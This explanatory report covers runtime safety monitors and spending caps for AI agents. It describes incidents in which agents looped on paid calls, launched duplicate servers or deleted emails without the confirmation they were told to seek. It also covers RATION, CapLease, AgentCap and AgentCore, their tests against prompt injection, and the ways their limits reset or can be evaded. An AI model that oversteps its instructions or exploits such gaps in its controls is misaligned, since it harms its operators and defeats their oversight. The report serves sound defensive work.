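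Before the tests, the researchers calculated the positions and headings from which each backup could recover on paths with different curves. As the robot drove, the monitor looked up the relevant results and allowed an action if at least one backup could recover afterwards. The researchers report that the design kept the robot safe when they introduced faults and protected it from the learned controller's errors. Each decision took the monitor 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the time between control decisions.

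These times show that the check can be fast enough for a small robot. But the monitor tracked only two quantities, the robot's sideways distance from the path and its heading, and the advance calculations become much harder as more quantities are added. Black-Box Simplex does most of its computation while the system is running, so a complex system needs a fast enough simulation.

### What the guarantee needs

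The monitor needs an accurate model of the system. Suppose it assumes that the car can brake at 5 m/s², but the road is slippery and the car manages only 2.5 m/s². The backup takes over at 50 metres, as planned, and the car hits the wall at about 14 m/s. Damage can also make the model wrong. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how a system responds, so that the original design no longer works. Engineers can require that recovery be possible in every condition in a chosen range, but the backup then has to take over earlier.

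The monitor also needs correct information about the current state. If the car's sensor overstates the distance to the wall by 5 metres, the backup takes over at 45 metres and the car hits the wall at about 7 m/s. Auto GCAS likewise cannot avoid an obstacle missing from its stored terrain data.

This problem is harder for machines that use AI to interpret camera images. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots that use large AI models. They point out that noise and uncertainty in perception carry over into the description of the world that later components use. They recommend that the perception software report "unknown" when unsure, so that the monitor can respond cautiously. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the Simplex approach to perception, where errors can otherwise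 mislead both the untrusted controller and the monitor.

The backup must work from the current state and act in time. Adhikary and Dey (2026) note in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* that existing methods for designing backups do not consider a deadline for correcting the system's course. Sha also says that faults in the untrusted software must not be able to corrupt the monitor or the backup. The proof would not hold if a malicious controller could rewrite the monitor's code.

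Finally, the backup needs a safe state to put the system in. A car can stop, an aircraft can circle, and a spacecraft can enter a safe orbit. An AI agent cannot unsend an email, so a backup for software agents has to work differently.

### Early takeovers and rapid switching

Engineers can rarely calculate the recoverable states exactly, so they use a smaller set that they can prove is safe. The monitor then sometimes intervenes when the untrusted controller could have continued safely. If the car's designers always assume a slippery road, the backup takes over at 90 metres even on dry roads, where 50 would be enough. Jäger and colleagues reduce these unnecessary interventions by considering only the path curvature that the robot is about to encounter, instead of every curvature it might face.

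The two controllers can also keep taking over from each other, which engineers call chattering. In the braking example, the backup brakes at 50 metres. The car soon slows enough to have room to spare, so the monitor returns control. The untrusted controller accelerates, and the backup brakes again. Every handover follows the rule, so the car does not hit the wall, but the repeated braking is uncomfortable for passengers and wears out the brakes.

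One remedy is to set a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it. Auto GCAS keeps control until the aircraft is on a path that clears the ground. Jäger and colleagues' robot returns to its untrusted controller only when it is well inside the region where its backup controller is stable. In other systems, a person has to assess the problem before returning control.

Hobbs and colleagues say the smoother adjustments of barrier functions eliminate chattering. Jäger and colleagues list chattering as a drawback of barrier functions, because small fluctuations near the edge can repeatedly switch the constraint on and off. Both could be right, since a filter that is smooth in theory may still react to noisy sensor readings.

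Simplex also adds software and hardware that can fail or be attacked. Hobbs and colleagues therefore advise against using it when a simple controller that engineers can fully verify would be enough.

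## AI agents that repeated a permitted action: incidents of 2025 and 2026

In 2026, several AI agents caused harm by repeating actions that their operators had given them access to perform. The published accounts of the first three cases below mention no cumulative cap, and in at least two of those cases a person had to notice the problem and shut the agent down.

### An accounting agent and a missing value

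A global financial services company used an AI agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounting ledger and let it read and change the billing databases directly. The agent found a corrupted null, a marker for a missing value, and the formatting tool it called to handle the record failed. It kept trying to correct the record, and in under an hour it made more than 15,000 paid calls to other software, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live transactions. *AI risk and resilience* (2026), published by Google's security consultancy Mandiant, reports the case without naming the company, and *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) analyses it.

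The average call cost about $3.30, and the agent made at least 250 calls a minute. A cumulative cap of $500 would have stopped it after about 150 calls, or roughly 36 seconds. Churchill says that somebody caught the loop but does not explain what ended it.

Churchill, who runs a group of unattended agents himself, recommends checking a spending budget and a limit on the rate of calls before each paid action. He also thinks an agent should stop and ask a person for help when it cannot resolve an error. That would have ended this incident almost immediately. But software tools often fail briefly and then work again, so an agent that never retried would interrupt people constantly. Allowing a few retries before asking for help is probably a better rule.

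A spending cap would have protected the company's live transactions only because the loop cost money. If the agent had changed records through a free tool, the damage would have grown without any spending to trigger the cap. To prevent such damage, Churchill recommends letting the agent propose corrections and having a person or a second check apply them.

### Duplicate servers on DN42

DN42 is a network on which hobbyists practise the techniques used to run the internet's backbone. On 9 May 2026, an AI agent asked its administrators for help joining, according to Lan Tian's *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026). The agent said its operator wanted an index of the network by the following week, when its Amazon Web Services (AWS) access key would expire. It could not register by itself because its instructions forbade it to write code in shared repositories.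 The operator had restricted this fairly harmless activity but had given the agent full access to an AWS account, through which it could spend thousands of dollars.

The agent decided that the job needed five large servers with 48 processors each, plus supporting services, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026). DN42 members estimated that a rented server costing $5 a month would have been enough. The agent then ran the template for this setup repeatedly, creating duplicates. The operator shut the agent down after about 24 hours. AWS charged the operator's card $6,531.30 and later agreed to accept $1,894. DN42 members had also tried traps meant to keep a language model busy, which may have prolonged the episode.

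This kind of repetition costs more than the formula *e* × *r* × *T* gives, because a server goes on costing money after the agent has started it. Suppose that one set of servers costs $10 an hour and the agent adds another set at the start of every hour. The bill is $10 for the first hour, $20 for the second and $240 for the twenty-fourth, or $3,000 for the day. Stopping the agent then would keep the hourly cost from rising, but the 24 sets would still cost $240 an hour until somebody deleted them. A cap for such an agent should therefore count the servers still running as well as the money already spent.

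Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant quoted by InfoQ, recommends blocking expensive types of server for the whole account. He argues that an agent that can launch only small servers "caps its own damage". This check applies to each launch separately, so an agent could still launch any number of small servers. But it would have helped a great deal here, because small servers are so much cheaper. A thousand servers at $5 a month would cost only about $167 a day. Adding a limit on how many servers may run at once would cap the damage.

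### A deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, told an agent called OpenClaw to confirm with her before acting on her email. The agent began deleting her emails in bulk without asking. According to ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, she had to switch off her Mac to stop it. Yue had first tried the agent on a dummy inbox. She later said that her real inbox was so large that the agent lost its original instruction.

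A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at a time, so the contents of the inbox presumably displaced the instruction. If so, the safeguard was least reliable when the agent had the most messages to delete, and a test on a small inbox could not reveal the problem. A separate program could count deletions regardless of what text the model still had and, for example, block the twenty-first until Yue approved it.

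An agent may also break an instruction that it still has. In another case that ICAEW describes, the coding agent Cursor deleted a user's data and, when asked why, quoted the rule against destructive commands that it had just broken. Even a written instruction that contains the word "never" is at best a soft threshold for an agent.

### Why a billing alert is not a cap

Many cloud customers set a budget and assume that it limits their spending. An AWS budget normally just sends a warning when spending reaches a chosen figure, though customers can also set it to act automatically, for example by removing permissions. But InfoQ explains that the cost data can be up to 24 hours old, so even an automatic response may come after the money is spent. Knight Capital's position monitor also relied on delayed data, though the delay was a matter of minutes.

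A 24-hour delay matters much less when spending is slow, as it was in one case at Amazon itself. *Amazon accidentally spent $1.8 million using Claude for menial coding task* (Morales, 2026) reports that the company spent that amount on a coding task for Anthropic's Claude and went 860% over budget. Nobody noticed for nearly five months, according to *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* (Udinmwen, 2026). These figures imply a budget of about $190,000, which the project passed after just over two weeks if spending was steady.

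| Case | Average spending | Further spending during a 24-hour delay |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting agent | At least $50,000 an hour | At least $1.2 million |
| DN42 agent | About $270 an hour | About $6,500 |
| Amazon coding task | About $500 an hour | About $12,000 |

An automatic stop based on day-old data would have worked well for Amazon, since $12,000 is only about 6% of the implied budget. For the accounting agent, the stop would have come almost a day after the incident ended. The DN42 operator's whole bill also built up within the one-day delay.

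InfoQ recommends watching actions instead of costs. AWS records within minutes that somebody has started a server or called a model, but the cost may not appear until the next day. An alert on these records would have reached the DN42 operator much sooner. Such an alert still depends on a person who is awake and able to respond, unless it also triggers an automatic block. For the accounting agent, a block that took five minutes would have allowed about $4,200 of charges, which a check before each call would have prevented.

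A bill can also keep rising after a customer pauses the service. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* mentions a customer in Japan whose bill rose from $44,000 to $128,000 after they had paused the service. Late reporting of earlier use or a pause that did not work properly could explain the increase. In either case, the amount shown at the time of the pause understated the final loss.

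### Caps that refill or rise

Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, paid for his AI coding sessions from a prepaid wallet. A prepaid wallet is a hard limit on spending only if it doesn't refill automatically, and Jenkins had set his to charge another $1,000 to his card whenever it was empty. He discovered over dinner that one weekend of coding had cost him $1,000 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *This CEO was out to dinner when he caught his AI agent*). Jenkins thought the agent's own mistakes accounted for much of the waste.

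Jenkins's $1,000 wallet limited only what he could spend between card charges, because each refill reset the limit. Many of his employees had to ask for approval when they reached a limit, but he had exempted himself. If he had needed approval too, someone would have had to decide whether to allow each refill, much as the European trading throttle stops trading until a member of staff allows it to resume.

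In a Google Cloud case, a spending limit rose because of the spending it was meant to stop. An outside attacker caused the loss, not an AI agent acting for the customer. The attacker found a web service that Jesse Davies, an Australian AI consultant, had published months earlier, and sent requests to its public address to use Google's AI models at Davies's expense. The attacker made more than 60,000 requests overnight, which cost A$25,672.86 (about US$18,400) in total and at most 43 Australian cents each on average.

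Davies had set a budget of A$10, but exceeding it only triggered an alert. He received the alert the next morning, after Google had charged A$10,000 to his card. Another A$15,000 of charges went through while he was talking to Google's support staff. His account also had a spending limit of $2,000. When the attacker's requests took spending past $1,000, Google automatically moved the account to a higher tier, where the limit was between $20,000 and $100,000. If Google had kept the original limit and enforced it promptly, the bill would have been roughly a tenth as large. Google appears to have eventually waived the charge, and the bank returned the payments that had gone through.

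An automatic increase keeps a growing business online when its customers suddenly use more of a service. But if a limit always rises when spending reaches half of it, steady spending will never reach the limit. Higher spending triggered the increase as a sign of healthy growth, but an attacker or a looping agent can also raise spending. The reset in the original MCAS had a similar fault. Google could avoid the problem by asking the customer to approve each increase through a separate channel, although this would briefly interrupt some businesses that really were growing.

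InfoQ describes another attack in which the customer had no effective limit. Attackers took access keys from a three-person agency's server and used them to run Claude models through AWS. The agency normally paid $10 to $15 a month, but its bill for one day was $14,000. These two cases don't show how often agents go wrong, but a cap that limits a thief's spending should also limit spending by a faulty agent with the same access.

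### A catalogue of 63 budget overruns

The best-known incidents tend to involve large sums. Sajjad Khan, an independent researcher, searched the public records of software projects for more ordinary ones. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) documents 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026 in which an AI agent or the software around it used more than the user expected. Tokens are the fragments of text by which AI companies measure and charge for the use of their models.

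Khan chose 21 agent projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report faults. Each project had stars from at least 1,000 users and either a budget setting or a fault report about runaway costs. He searched the projects' reports for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", and kept 110 of 167 candidates. Of these, 63 were confirmed overruns, 28 were cases in which a project's maintainers acknowledged a missing or broken budget control, 14 were requests for such a control, and 5 were borderline.

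He sorted all 110 reports, not only the confirmed overruns, by their main cause.

| Main cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| Repeated attempts at a failing step | 27 |
| Costs that users could not see properly | 22 |
| Ever longer input to the model | 13 |
| Growing amounts of stored data | 13 |
| No budget control | 12 |
| Several sub-agents spending at once | 11 |
| Settings for the AI provider that the software silently dropped | 6 |
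| Images and other media that greatly increased the input | 6 |

These counts are rough. A second person sorted the reports independently and agreed only moderately with the first on the causes, with a score of 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed much more on the type of report, such as a fault report or a feature request, with a score of 0.84.

Each repeated call to a model can cost more than the last, because an agent often sends the whole conversation so far with every call. If each of 100 calls adds 1,000 tokens, the last call sends 100,000 tokens, and all the calls together send about 5 million. A limit of 100 calls would not account for this increase. Some single calls are also very large. In one of Khan's cases, a component meant to monitor an agent used up to 2 million tokens in one call.

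Most losses that users reported were much smaller than those in the news. The largest was about $2,150. One Claude Code user lost $235 in four days to a loop in the step that shortens a long conversation so the model can continue. The activity log of a second report about the same kind of loop listed at least ten more reports from August to December 2025.

The catalogue cannot show how common overruns are. Khan chose projects partly because they had reports of this problem, and he searched for words that describe it. He included only public reports in English and left out closed products. A bank whose agent wastes $50,000 is unlikely to report it on GitHub, and a user who loses two dollars may not bother. The increase in the yearly numbers, from 18 in 2023 to 52 in 2025, may reflect only the growing use of agents.

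Khan also examined 20 popular agent projects, which he had chosen without looking for cost problems, to check whether his search terms had created the pattern. He found candidate reports in 12 of them, with the same main causes. This is decent evidence that the problem is widespread among such projects, although only one person classified the reports and many still lacked full evidence.

Khan also reports finding no case in which anyone prevented an overrun before a user had paid for it. Little follows from this, because he searched for overruns that had happened. When a cap works, the agent stops and there is usually nothing to report. Readers can learn a lot from the catalogue about how spending gets out of control, but very little about how often existing limits succeed.

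### Guards that let one more call through

Many spending guards for agents add up the cost after each call and refuse the next call once the total has passed the limit. If the limit is $1.00 and each call costs 30 cents, the total after three calls is 90 cents, so the guard allows a fourth and stops the agent at $1.20. The overshoot can be almost as large as the most expensive possible call. If 50 calls are already under way when the total passes the limit, all 50 may add to the overshoot.

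Khan tested five common guards on an agent caught in a retry loop, with a spending cap of two cents. Three guards limited the number of steps or turns and did not track spending, while the other two counted spending after each call. All five let the agent exceed the cap in all 30 runs. Khan's own program checked before each call and never let the agent exceed the cap. In a similar test with a cap of about half a cent, the guards that counted steps let spending reach as much as 14 times the cap.

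The 30 runs were almost identical because Khan had turned off the randomness in the model's answers, so they amount to little more than one observation for each guard. In a separate test with varying randomness, his program stayed within its cap in all 160 runs and never wrongly refused a call. The tiny caps also make a single extra call look important. With a cap of $100 and calls that cost ten cents, a guard that checks after each call would go over by at most ten cents if the agent makes one call at a time. Checking before the call matters much more when one call can be very expensive, when many run at once, or when the action is an irreversible deletion or payment.

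Checking the budget before a call is hard because the cost depends on the length of an answer the model has not yet written. Khan's program therefore makes a high estimate of the cost, based on the size of the request and the longest answer allowed. If the remaining budget cannot cover the estimate, the program refuses the call. Otherwise it reserves that amount, makes the call, and returns the unused part to the budget. The SEC's rule likewise requires brokers to count orders when they send them.

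The default estimate was on average about six times the real cost. A call that costs 10 cents may therefore need 60 cents left in the budget, so the agent stops early. In a trial with a five-cent cap, the program allowed 22 calls and refused 18, leaving about a fifth of the budget unspent. Counting the tokens exactly before each call makes the estimate nearly equal to the real cost, but adds about one to two seconds per call. The estimate can also be too low for models that charge for hidden reasoning, because the limit on the length of the answer does not cover it. For these models, Khan recommends first using the provider's own limit on reasoning.

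### Sharing a budget between sub-agents

A check before each call can still fail if several sub-agents share a budget. Khan gave three sub-agents a joint budget of 60 units, and each call actually used 23. In all 30 runs, all three checked the budget before any of them had recorded its usage, so every check passed and together they used 69 units.

Khan compared a lock with dividing the budget in advance. The lock let only one sub-agent at a time check the budget and reserve its share. One sub-agent ran, the other two had to stop, and spending was 23. Dividing the budget gave each sub-agent 20 units, but each call required a reservation of 31, so none could run and nothing was spent. When Khan raised the budget to 100, all three ran and spent a total of 69. Dividing a budget keeps total spending within the cap but can leave each share too small to use, a trade-off that brokers also face when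 they divide a customer's limit among several exchanges.

Khan's main proposal is to make the second remedy hard to get wrong. He wrote his program in Rust, a programming language that can prevent code from using a value again after handing it over, and he made each budget such a value. A programmer who tries to copy a budget, or to spend it after dividing it among sub-agents, gets an error before the program can run.

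This protects against programmers' mistakes but doesn't make the cap stricter. A four-line Python counter also stayed within the cap in all 30 runs with a single agent, as long as it used the same estimate and checked first. With a lock added, it did equally well with three sub-agents. None of the 21 projects in the catalogue uses Rust, so for most developers the practical remedy is the plain counter, with a lock if agents share it.

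## Authorisation systems that keep a running total for AI agents

A counter with a lock can enforce a budget, but somebody still has to decide what it counts and what the limit is. RATION, a system from the AI company Perplexity and two US universities, sets limits separately for each task. Du and colleagues trace the idea to a 2004 report by JASON, a group of scientific advisers to the US government, which proposed that decisions about access should consider acceptable risk. RATION keeps a separate running total for each quantity and compares each total with its own limit, rather than combining everything into one risk score.

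### How RATION sets and enforces limits

RATION mainly defends against prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into a web page, file or tool result that the agent will read. A language model called the Provisioner writes the policy before the agent reads any such material.

The Provisioner first assigns the user's request to a category of similar past tasks, such as payments or scheduling. Each category has a list of the tools that agents used in those tasks, and behavioural thresholds for the number of tool calls, calls that change data or contact other parties, and tokens. Each threshold is the 95th percentile of past runs without attacks, or the highest value among those runs if there were fewer than 20. A request that fits no category gets every available tool and the loosest thresholds of any category.

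The Provisioner then extracts the limits the user stated. If the user asks the agent to email a report to Alice using at most two messages, the policy permits one recipient and two emails. A user can also limit the amount in a single call or the total amount across calls.

While the agent works, an ordinary program called the Risk Monitor handles each proposed call as follows:

1. It checks the tool and its arguments against the rules for single calls.
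2. It adds the call to the quantities accumulated so far and compares each sum with its limit.
3. If the call would break a limit that the user stated, or uses a tool that is not on the list, the monitor blocks it and tells the agent which rule it broke.
4. If the call would only exceed a behavioural threshold, the monitor holds it and asks the agent to reread the user's request. The agent may propose the call again if it still thinks the action is necessary. The monitor also raises that threshold by half.
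5. If the call passes every check, the monitor lets it run and then updates the totals.

Blocked and held calls do not add to the action totals. The monitor counts tokens only after the model has used them.

### What the tests found

Du and colleagues tested RATION on four collections of simulated tasks. The hardest, DTap, covers 14 areas of work, and an automated attacker generated its prompt injections. The agent used GPT-5.4 on DTap and GPT-4.1 on the other three.

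| Test collection | Attacks that succeeded, without and with RATION | Tasks completed when not attacked | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% → 16.5% | 80.7% → 80.4% | 65.7% → 69.1% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% → 1.4% | 68.3% → 63.3% | 55.1% → 57.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% → 0.0% | 86.0% → 83.6% | 58.2% → 76.9% |
| ASB | 46.8% → 0.0% | 77.8% → 80.0% | 47.5% → 59.0% |

RATION prevented most attacks with little loss of useful work. The largest loss, 5 percentage points on AgentDyn, is well within the margin of error of about 12 points. On DTap, a stricter defence called Tool Filter let only 11.2% of attacks succeed, but the agent completed just 27.3% of its tasks under attack.

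RATION's effect varied widely between areas of work. With GPT-5.4, the attack success rate fell from 40.6% to 4.0% in customer service, but only from 48.5% to 39.4% in medical tasks. RATION also reduced the average success rate of attacks on four other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The running totals account for only part of RATION's effect. The researchers switched on its controls one after another in AgentDyn and in DTap's telecom tasks.

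| Controls switched on | Successful attacks, telecom | Successful attacks, AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 53.7% |
| User's limits on single calls | 17.2% | 22.4% |
| Also the user's limits on totals | 14.7% | 9.1% |
| Also the list of tools | 6.4% | 5.9% |
| Also the behavioural thresholds | 6.4% | 1.4% |

The two kinds of running total, the user's and the behavioural thresholds, account for about a third of the improvement on AgentDyn but only 7% in telecom. Adding the components in a different order might change these shares. Single-call rules do well because many injected instructions require an action the user never asked for, such as an email to a stranger, and one such action is enough for the attack to succeed. The tests recorded whether each attack reached its goal, and did not measure how much damage a long series of permitted actions could do.

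A smaller experiment more closely resembles the repeated failures in Khan's catalogue. The researchers gave an agent 12 web tasks in which the requested page was missing. Without a defence, the agent responded unsafely in 10 of them, typically by probing parts of the website that the user had not mentioned. It also responded unsafely in two of 18 other tasks, in which the website refused requests because it had received too many. With RATION, the agent responded unsafely in none of the 30 tasks. Du and colleagues credit the accumulated totals, but in this experiment they did not test the totals separately from RATION's other controls.

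### A threshold that keeps rising

The behavioural thresholds do not bound the total, because the monitor multiplies a threshold by 1.5 each time it intervenes. After ten interventions, the threshold is about 58 times its original value (1.5¹⁰ ≈ 57.7).

Suppose the refund agent starts with a threshold of 10 calls that change data, and proposes every held refund again. The monitor holds the 11th refund, then the 16th, the 23rd and the 34th. The holds become rarer as the total grows. By the 800th refund, the monitor has held only 11, and it will not hold another until the 865th.

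Asking an agent to reconsider helps if the agent has strayed from the user's request and can recognise this. The accounting agent that made 15,000 calls was trying to do its assigned job, so it might well have decided that every retry was necessary. An attacker can also tell the agent in advance how to respond, as Du and colleagues did with an injected message that told it to repeat the same call if a checkpoint questioned it. Only 0.6% of these attacks succeeded against RATION, but the attack was weak to begin with, since only 9.0% succeeded without any defence.

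The only hard limits on totals are those the user states, and many requests state none. The Provisioner's instructions forbid it to add restrictions that the user did not state. If it fails twice to produce valid constraints, the task goes ahead without any. Each total also covers only one task, so a user who makes ten requests gives the agent ten separate allowances.

A simple improvement would let a threshold rise only twice before a person must approve further actions. The refund agent could then issue at most 22 refunds by itself. Du and colleagues expect systems with a user present to ask that user when a call breaks the policy, but their tests used fully autonomous agents.

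### Reserving money before spending it

Khan's test with three sub-agents showed that agents working in parallel can overspend a shared budget unless each reserves the amount it needs before spending it. For example, if two agents share a $100 budget and neither reserves money first, both could make an $80 payment.

| Step | Check the balance, then pay | Reserve the amount, then pay |
|---|---|---|
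| 1 | Agent A reads a balance of $100 | Agent A requests $80, and the ledger checks and reserves it in one step |
| 2 | Agent B also reads a balance of $100 | Agent B requests $80, and the ledger refuses because only $20 is available |
| 3 | Agent A pays $80 | Agent A pays $80 |
| 4 | Agent B pays $80 | Agent B does not pay |
| Total spent | $160 | $80 |

The ledger needs the payment's outcome to settle a reservation. If the payment succeeded, the ledger records the $80 as spent. If it definitely failed, the ledger releases the $80 and agent B can try again. If agent A crashes before it receives the result, the ledger should keep the money reserved, because the payment may have gone through. Until someone confirms the outcome, the agents can spend only the remaining $20.

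An approval can also become out of date between the check and the action. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes an agent that gets approval to release software, prepares the release, and carries it out after the owner has withdrawn the approval. In the paper's tests with three models, the ordinary publishing step accepted all 12 software changes whose approval the owner had withdrawn.

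His remedy is an expiring, single-use reservation for one exact change. The system that makes the change uses up the reservation in the same indivisible step. With this protection, none of the 12 changes went through. If an agent abandons its task, the reservation expires, which is safe because the receiving system will not act on an expired reservation. It would not be safe to release agent A's $80 after a fixed time while the bank might still be processing the payment.

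### CapLease: one approval, several payments

Suppose a user approves one transfer of $500. The agent receives a single-use token and the bank makes the transfer, but its confirmation gets lost. The agent cannot tell whether the transfer happened, so it asks again, receives a new token and transfers another $500.

*Beyond Single-Use Tokens* calls this semantic replay and tests how often agents create the conditions for it. The researchers gave models from three families 282 high-risk actions with uncertain results. The agent proposed an equivalent action again in 39.8% of 10,152 runs. The rate was 58% when the confirmation was lost, 46% after a timeout, and 24% after a restart or a handover to another agent.

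The researchers' remedy, CapLease, attaches the budget to the user's approval instead of to a token:

1. When the user confirms an action, CapLease stores a lasting record of the action, the confirmation and the permitted number of executions. If the agent asks again, it gets the same record and no additional budget.
2. Before the action runs, CapLease changes one permitted execution from "issued" to "prepared" in an indivisible step. If several agents try to use the same execution, only one succeeds.
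3. CapLease sends the request to the bank or other service with a key that stays the same for every retry.
4. When the service returns a receipt with that key, CapLease marks the execution as "committed".
5. If no receipt arrives, CapLease sends the request again with the same key. A service that recognises the key returns the earlier result and does not repeat the action.

CapLease prevented every duplicate in the replay tests. It also did so in 12,000 trials in which the researchers killed and restarted processes, provided that the receiving service recognised repeated keys. When the service did not recognise them, some actions happened twice. CapLease can limit how many executions it starts, but it cannot detect whether such a service acted before a crash.

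An ordinary server-side ledger that stored the same records worked equally well. Developers can therefore get this protection without a new kind of token, as long as the record survives crashes and covers every retry.

The record helps only if CapLease can match equivalent requests that are worded differently. For example, an agent might ask to pay "$500" to "Bob" and later "500.00 USD" to Bob's account number. In a test on pairs of requests, rules written for each tool reduced the share of equivalent requests that were treated as new from 13.9% to 0.9%. The rules did not treat any different requests as equivalent. A user who wants to send $500 twice can confirm twice or approve two executions at the start.

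### AgentCap: budgets for sub-agents

An agent that delegates work to sub-agents must also give them some of its authority. AgentCap (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, *AGENTCAP*, 2026) is designed to ensure that no sub-agent receives more authority than its parent holds.

For each tool call, the agent states a purpose and asks a policy engine for a token. The engine checks seven conditions, including whether the agent has completed any required earlier steps and whether sensitive details, such as a payment's recipient, come from a trusted source. It then issues a signed token for one action on one resource, with an expiry time and a maximum number of calls. In the sample banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and allows one call. A gateway in front of the tools checks the token before passing on the call.

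A parent agent can sign a new token for a sub-agent under these rules:

- The action and resource must stay the same.
- The number of calls and the lifetime may not exceed the parent's.
- The number of further levels of delegation must be smaller than the parent's.

Before the gateway accepts a sub-agent's call, it checks every link from the sub-agent's token back to the original.

In controlled tests, AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to enlarge delegated authority or use it in an unrelated session. On AgentDojo, it reduced the success rate of prompt injections from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o, and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4. The AgentDojo results mainly reflect the rules on purposes and arguments, since the benchmark does not measure overspending by sub-agents.

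The delegation rules compare each sub-agent's budget with its parent's but do not add up the sub-agents' budgets. Suppose a parent may make 10 calls and gives each of three sub-agents a token for 10. Each token obeys the rules, but together the sub-agents can make 30 calls. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao do not describe any deduction from the parent's budget that would prevent this.

CapLease does make this deduction, because it uses up or reserves part of the parent's budget when it creates a sub-agent's allowance. The parent could give three calls to each sub-agent and keep one, and the total would remain 10. The drawback, as with Khan's divided budget, is that one sub-agent may run out while another has calls to spare.

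AgentCap's budgets also reset easily. None of its seven conditions for issuing a token depends on how many tokens the agent has already used, so an agent that has spent a one-call token can ask for another. AgentCap keeps a trust score for each agent, which falls after refused or abnormal calls, and the agent can eventually lose all its authority as a result. But normal results raise the score, so a long series of refunds that each looked normal would make the agent more trusted.

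### Agenra: permissions that use up the wrong budget

Giving an agent more permission can stop it from doing something it could do before. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) shows how this happens with permissions that run out.

Suppose an agent may delete file A once and file B once. The system checks the agent's permissions in order and counts each deletion against the first one that allows it. Permission 1 covers one deletion of B, and permission 2 covers one deletion of A. A developer then widens permission 1 to cover one deletion of either file.

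| What the agent tries to delete | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | Both allowed | B refused |
| B, then A | Both allowed | Both allowed |
| A, then A again | Second deletion refused | Both allowed |

In the first row, the deletion of A now uses permission 1, so no permission is left for B. Testing only the order in the second row would not reveal the problem. In the third row, the agent can now delete A twice (for example, if someone restores it after the first deletion), although nobody meant to allow that.

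Counting the deletion of A against the permission that covers nothing else would solve this example, but no rule for choosing permissions works in every case. Suppose one permission covers one deletion of A or B, and another covers one deletion of A or C. If the agent deletes A first, the system must count that deletion against one of them. Using the first permission blocks a later deletion of B, and using the second blocks a later deletion of C, so the system cannot choose correctly without knowing what the agent will need next.

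Agenra keeps the simple first-fit rule and checks changes to permissions before they take effect. It looks for a proof that every series of calls the old permissions allowed will still work under the new ones. The proof must show that whenever the old permissions would allow a call, the new ones would too, and that this remains true after each call is counted against a quota. Some changes always pass, such as raising a quota, adding a permission at the end of the list, or reordering permissions that never cover the same action. For other changes, Agenra proposes a way to match the old and new counts, and the proof checker Lean verifies it.

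Agenra approved all 21 test changes that preserved every existing workflow and none of the 30 that broke at least one. It also approved a real change to Dyad, an open-source app builder, that raised a free-message quota from five to ten. The researchers wrote the 51 test changes themselves, so the results do not measure how often developers break existing workflows.

A change that preserves every old workflow can still be unsafe. In one of the researchers' examples, an agent is allowed to send a report only once. Raising that quota to two breaks no existing workflow, but it lets the agent send the report again if a reviewer approves. Agenra therefore checks separately whether a change preserves useful work and whether it prevents forbidden actions.

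While an agent is running, Agenra requires each action to fit both the user's permissions and a separate set from the application. It reserves the units the action needs from both sets and deducts them only if both have enough. The proofs assume that calls happen one at a time, so they do not cover two agents reading the same $100 balance at once.

### What Amazon's AgentCore limits

Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for building and running agents, includes controls on accumulated actions. According to AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*, tool calls pass through a gateway outside the agent's code, where customers can set two kinds of limit.

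One kind is a temporal policy, a rule that depends on what the agent did earlier in the same session. An example in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* refuses a transfer if it would bring the total for the last five minutes to 3,000 or more. With transfers of 1,000 each, it allows two and refuses the third. It counts a transfer when the gateway authorises it, so a payment that is slow to complete is still counted.

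The other kind is a rate limit on requests, tokens or open connections. According to AWS's *Rate limit metrics*, customers can set these limits only per second or per minute. AWS's example limit of 50,000 tokens a minute still allows 72 million tokens a day.

The table applies both kinds to the earlier refund agent, which issues 20 refunds of $50 a minute.

| AgentCore setting | Most in 40 minutes | Most in 24 hours | Most in 30 days |
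|---|---|---|---|
| Total must stay below $3,000 in any 5 minutes, one session | $23,600 | $849,600 | about $25.5 million |
| Total must stay below $3,000 in any 24 hours, one session | $2,950 | $2,950 | $88,500 |
| The same 24-hour limit, with a new session for each refund | $40,000 | $1,440,000 | $43.2 million |
| Rate limit of 2 requests a minute | about $4,000 | about $144,000 | about $4.3 million |

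A temporal policy therefore caps a total within one session and one time window. Over longer periods it works like a rate limit, because old transfers drop out of the window. The longest window is 24 hours, according to AWS's *Temporal policies*. A customer who wants to cap an agent's spending for a year has to keep that total somewhere else, for instance in the payment system.

The program that calls the gateway can easily reset the total, because it supplies the session ID and a new ID starts with an empty history. AWS therefore warns that a limit on calls per session is not a security control against a determined caller. The risk is smaller if a trusted program sets the ID and the model cannot change it. But even a trusted program may reset the total by starting a new session after a crash or for each new conversation.

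Adding or updating a temporal policy also resets the count, because AWS ends the active sessions and their replacements start from zero. Suppose an agent has transferred $2,000 and an administrator lowers the limit from $3,000 to $1,000. The agent can transfer almost another $1,000 in its next session. The administrator should block transfers before changing the limit.

Inactivity does not cause this problem. According to AWS, a session expires after 24 hours without activity. By then, every earlier action is too old to count, even in the longest possible window.

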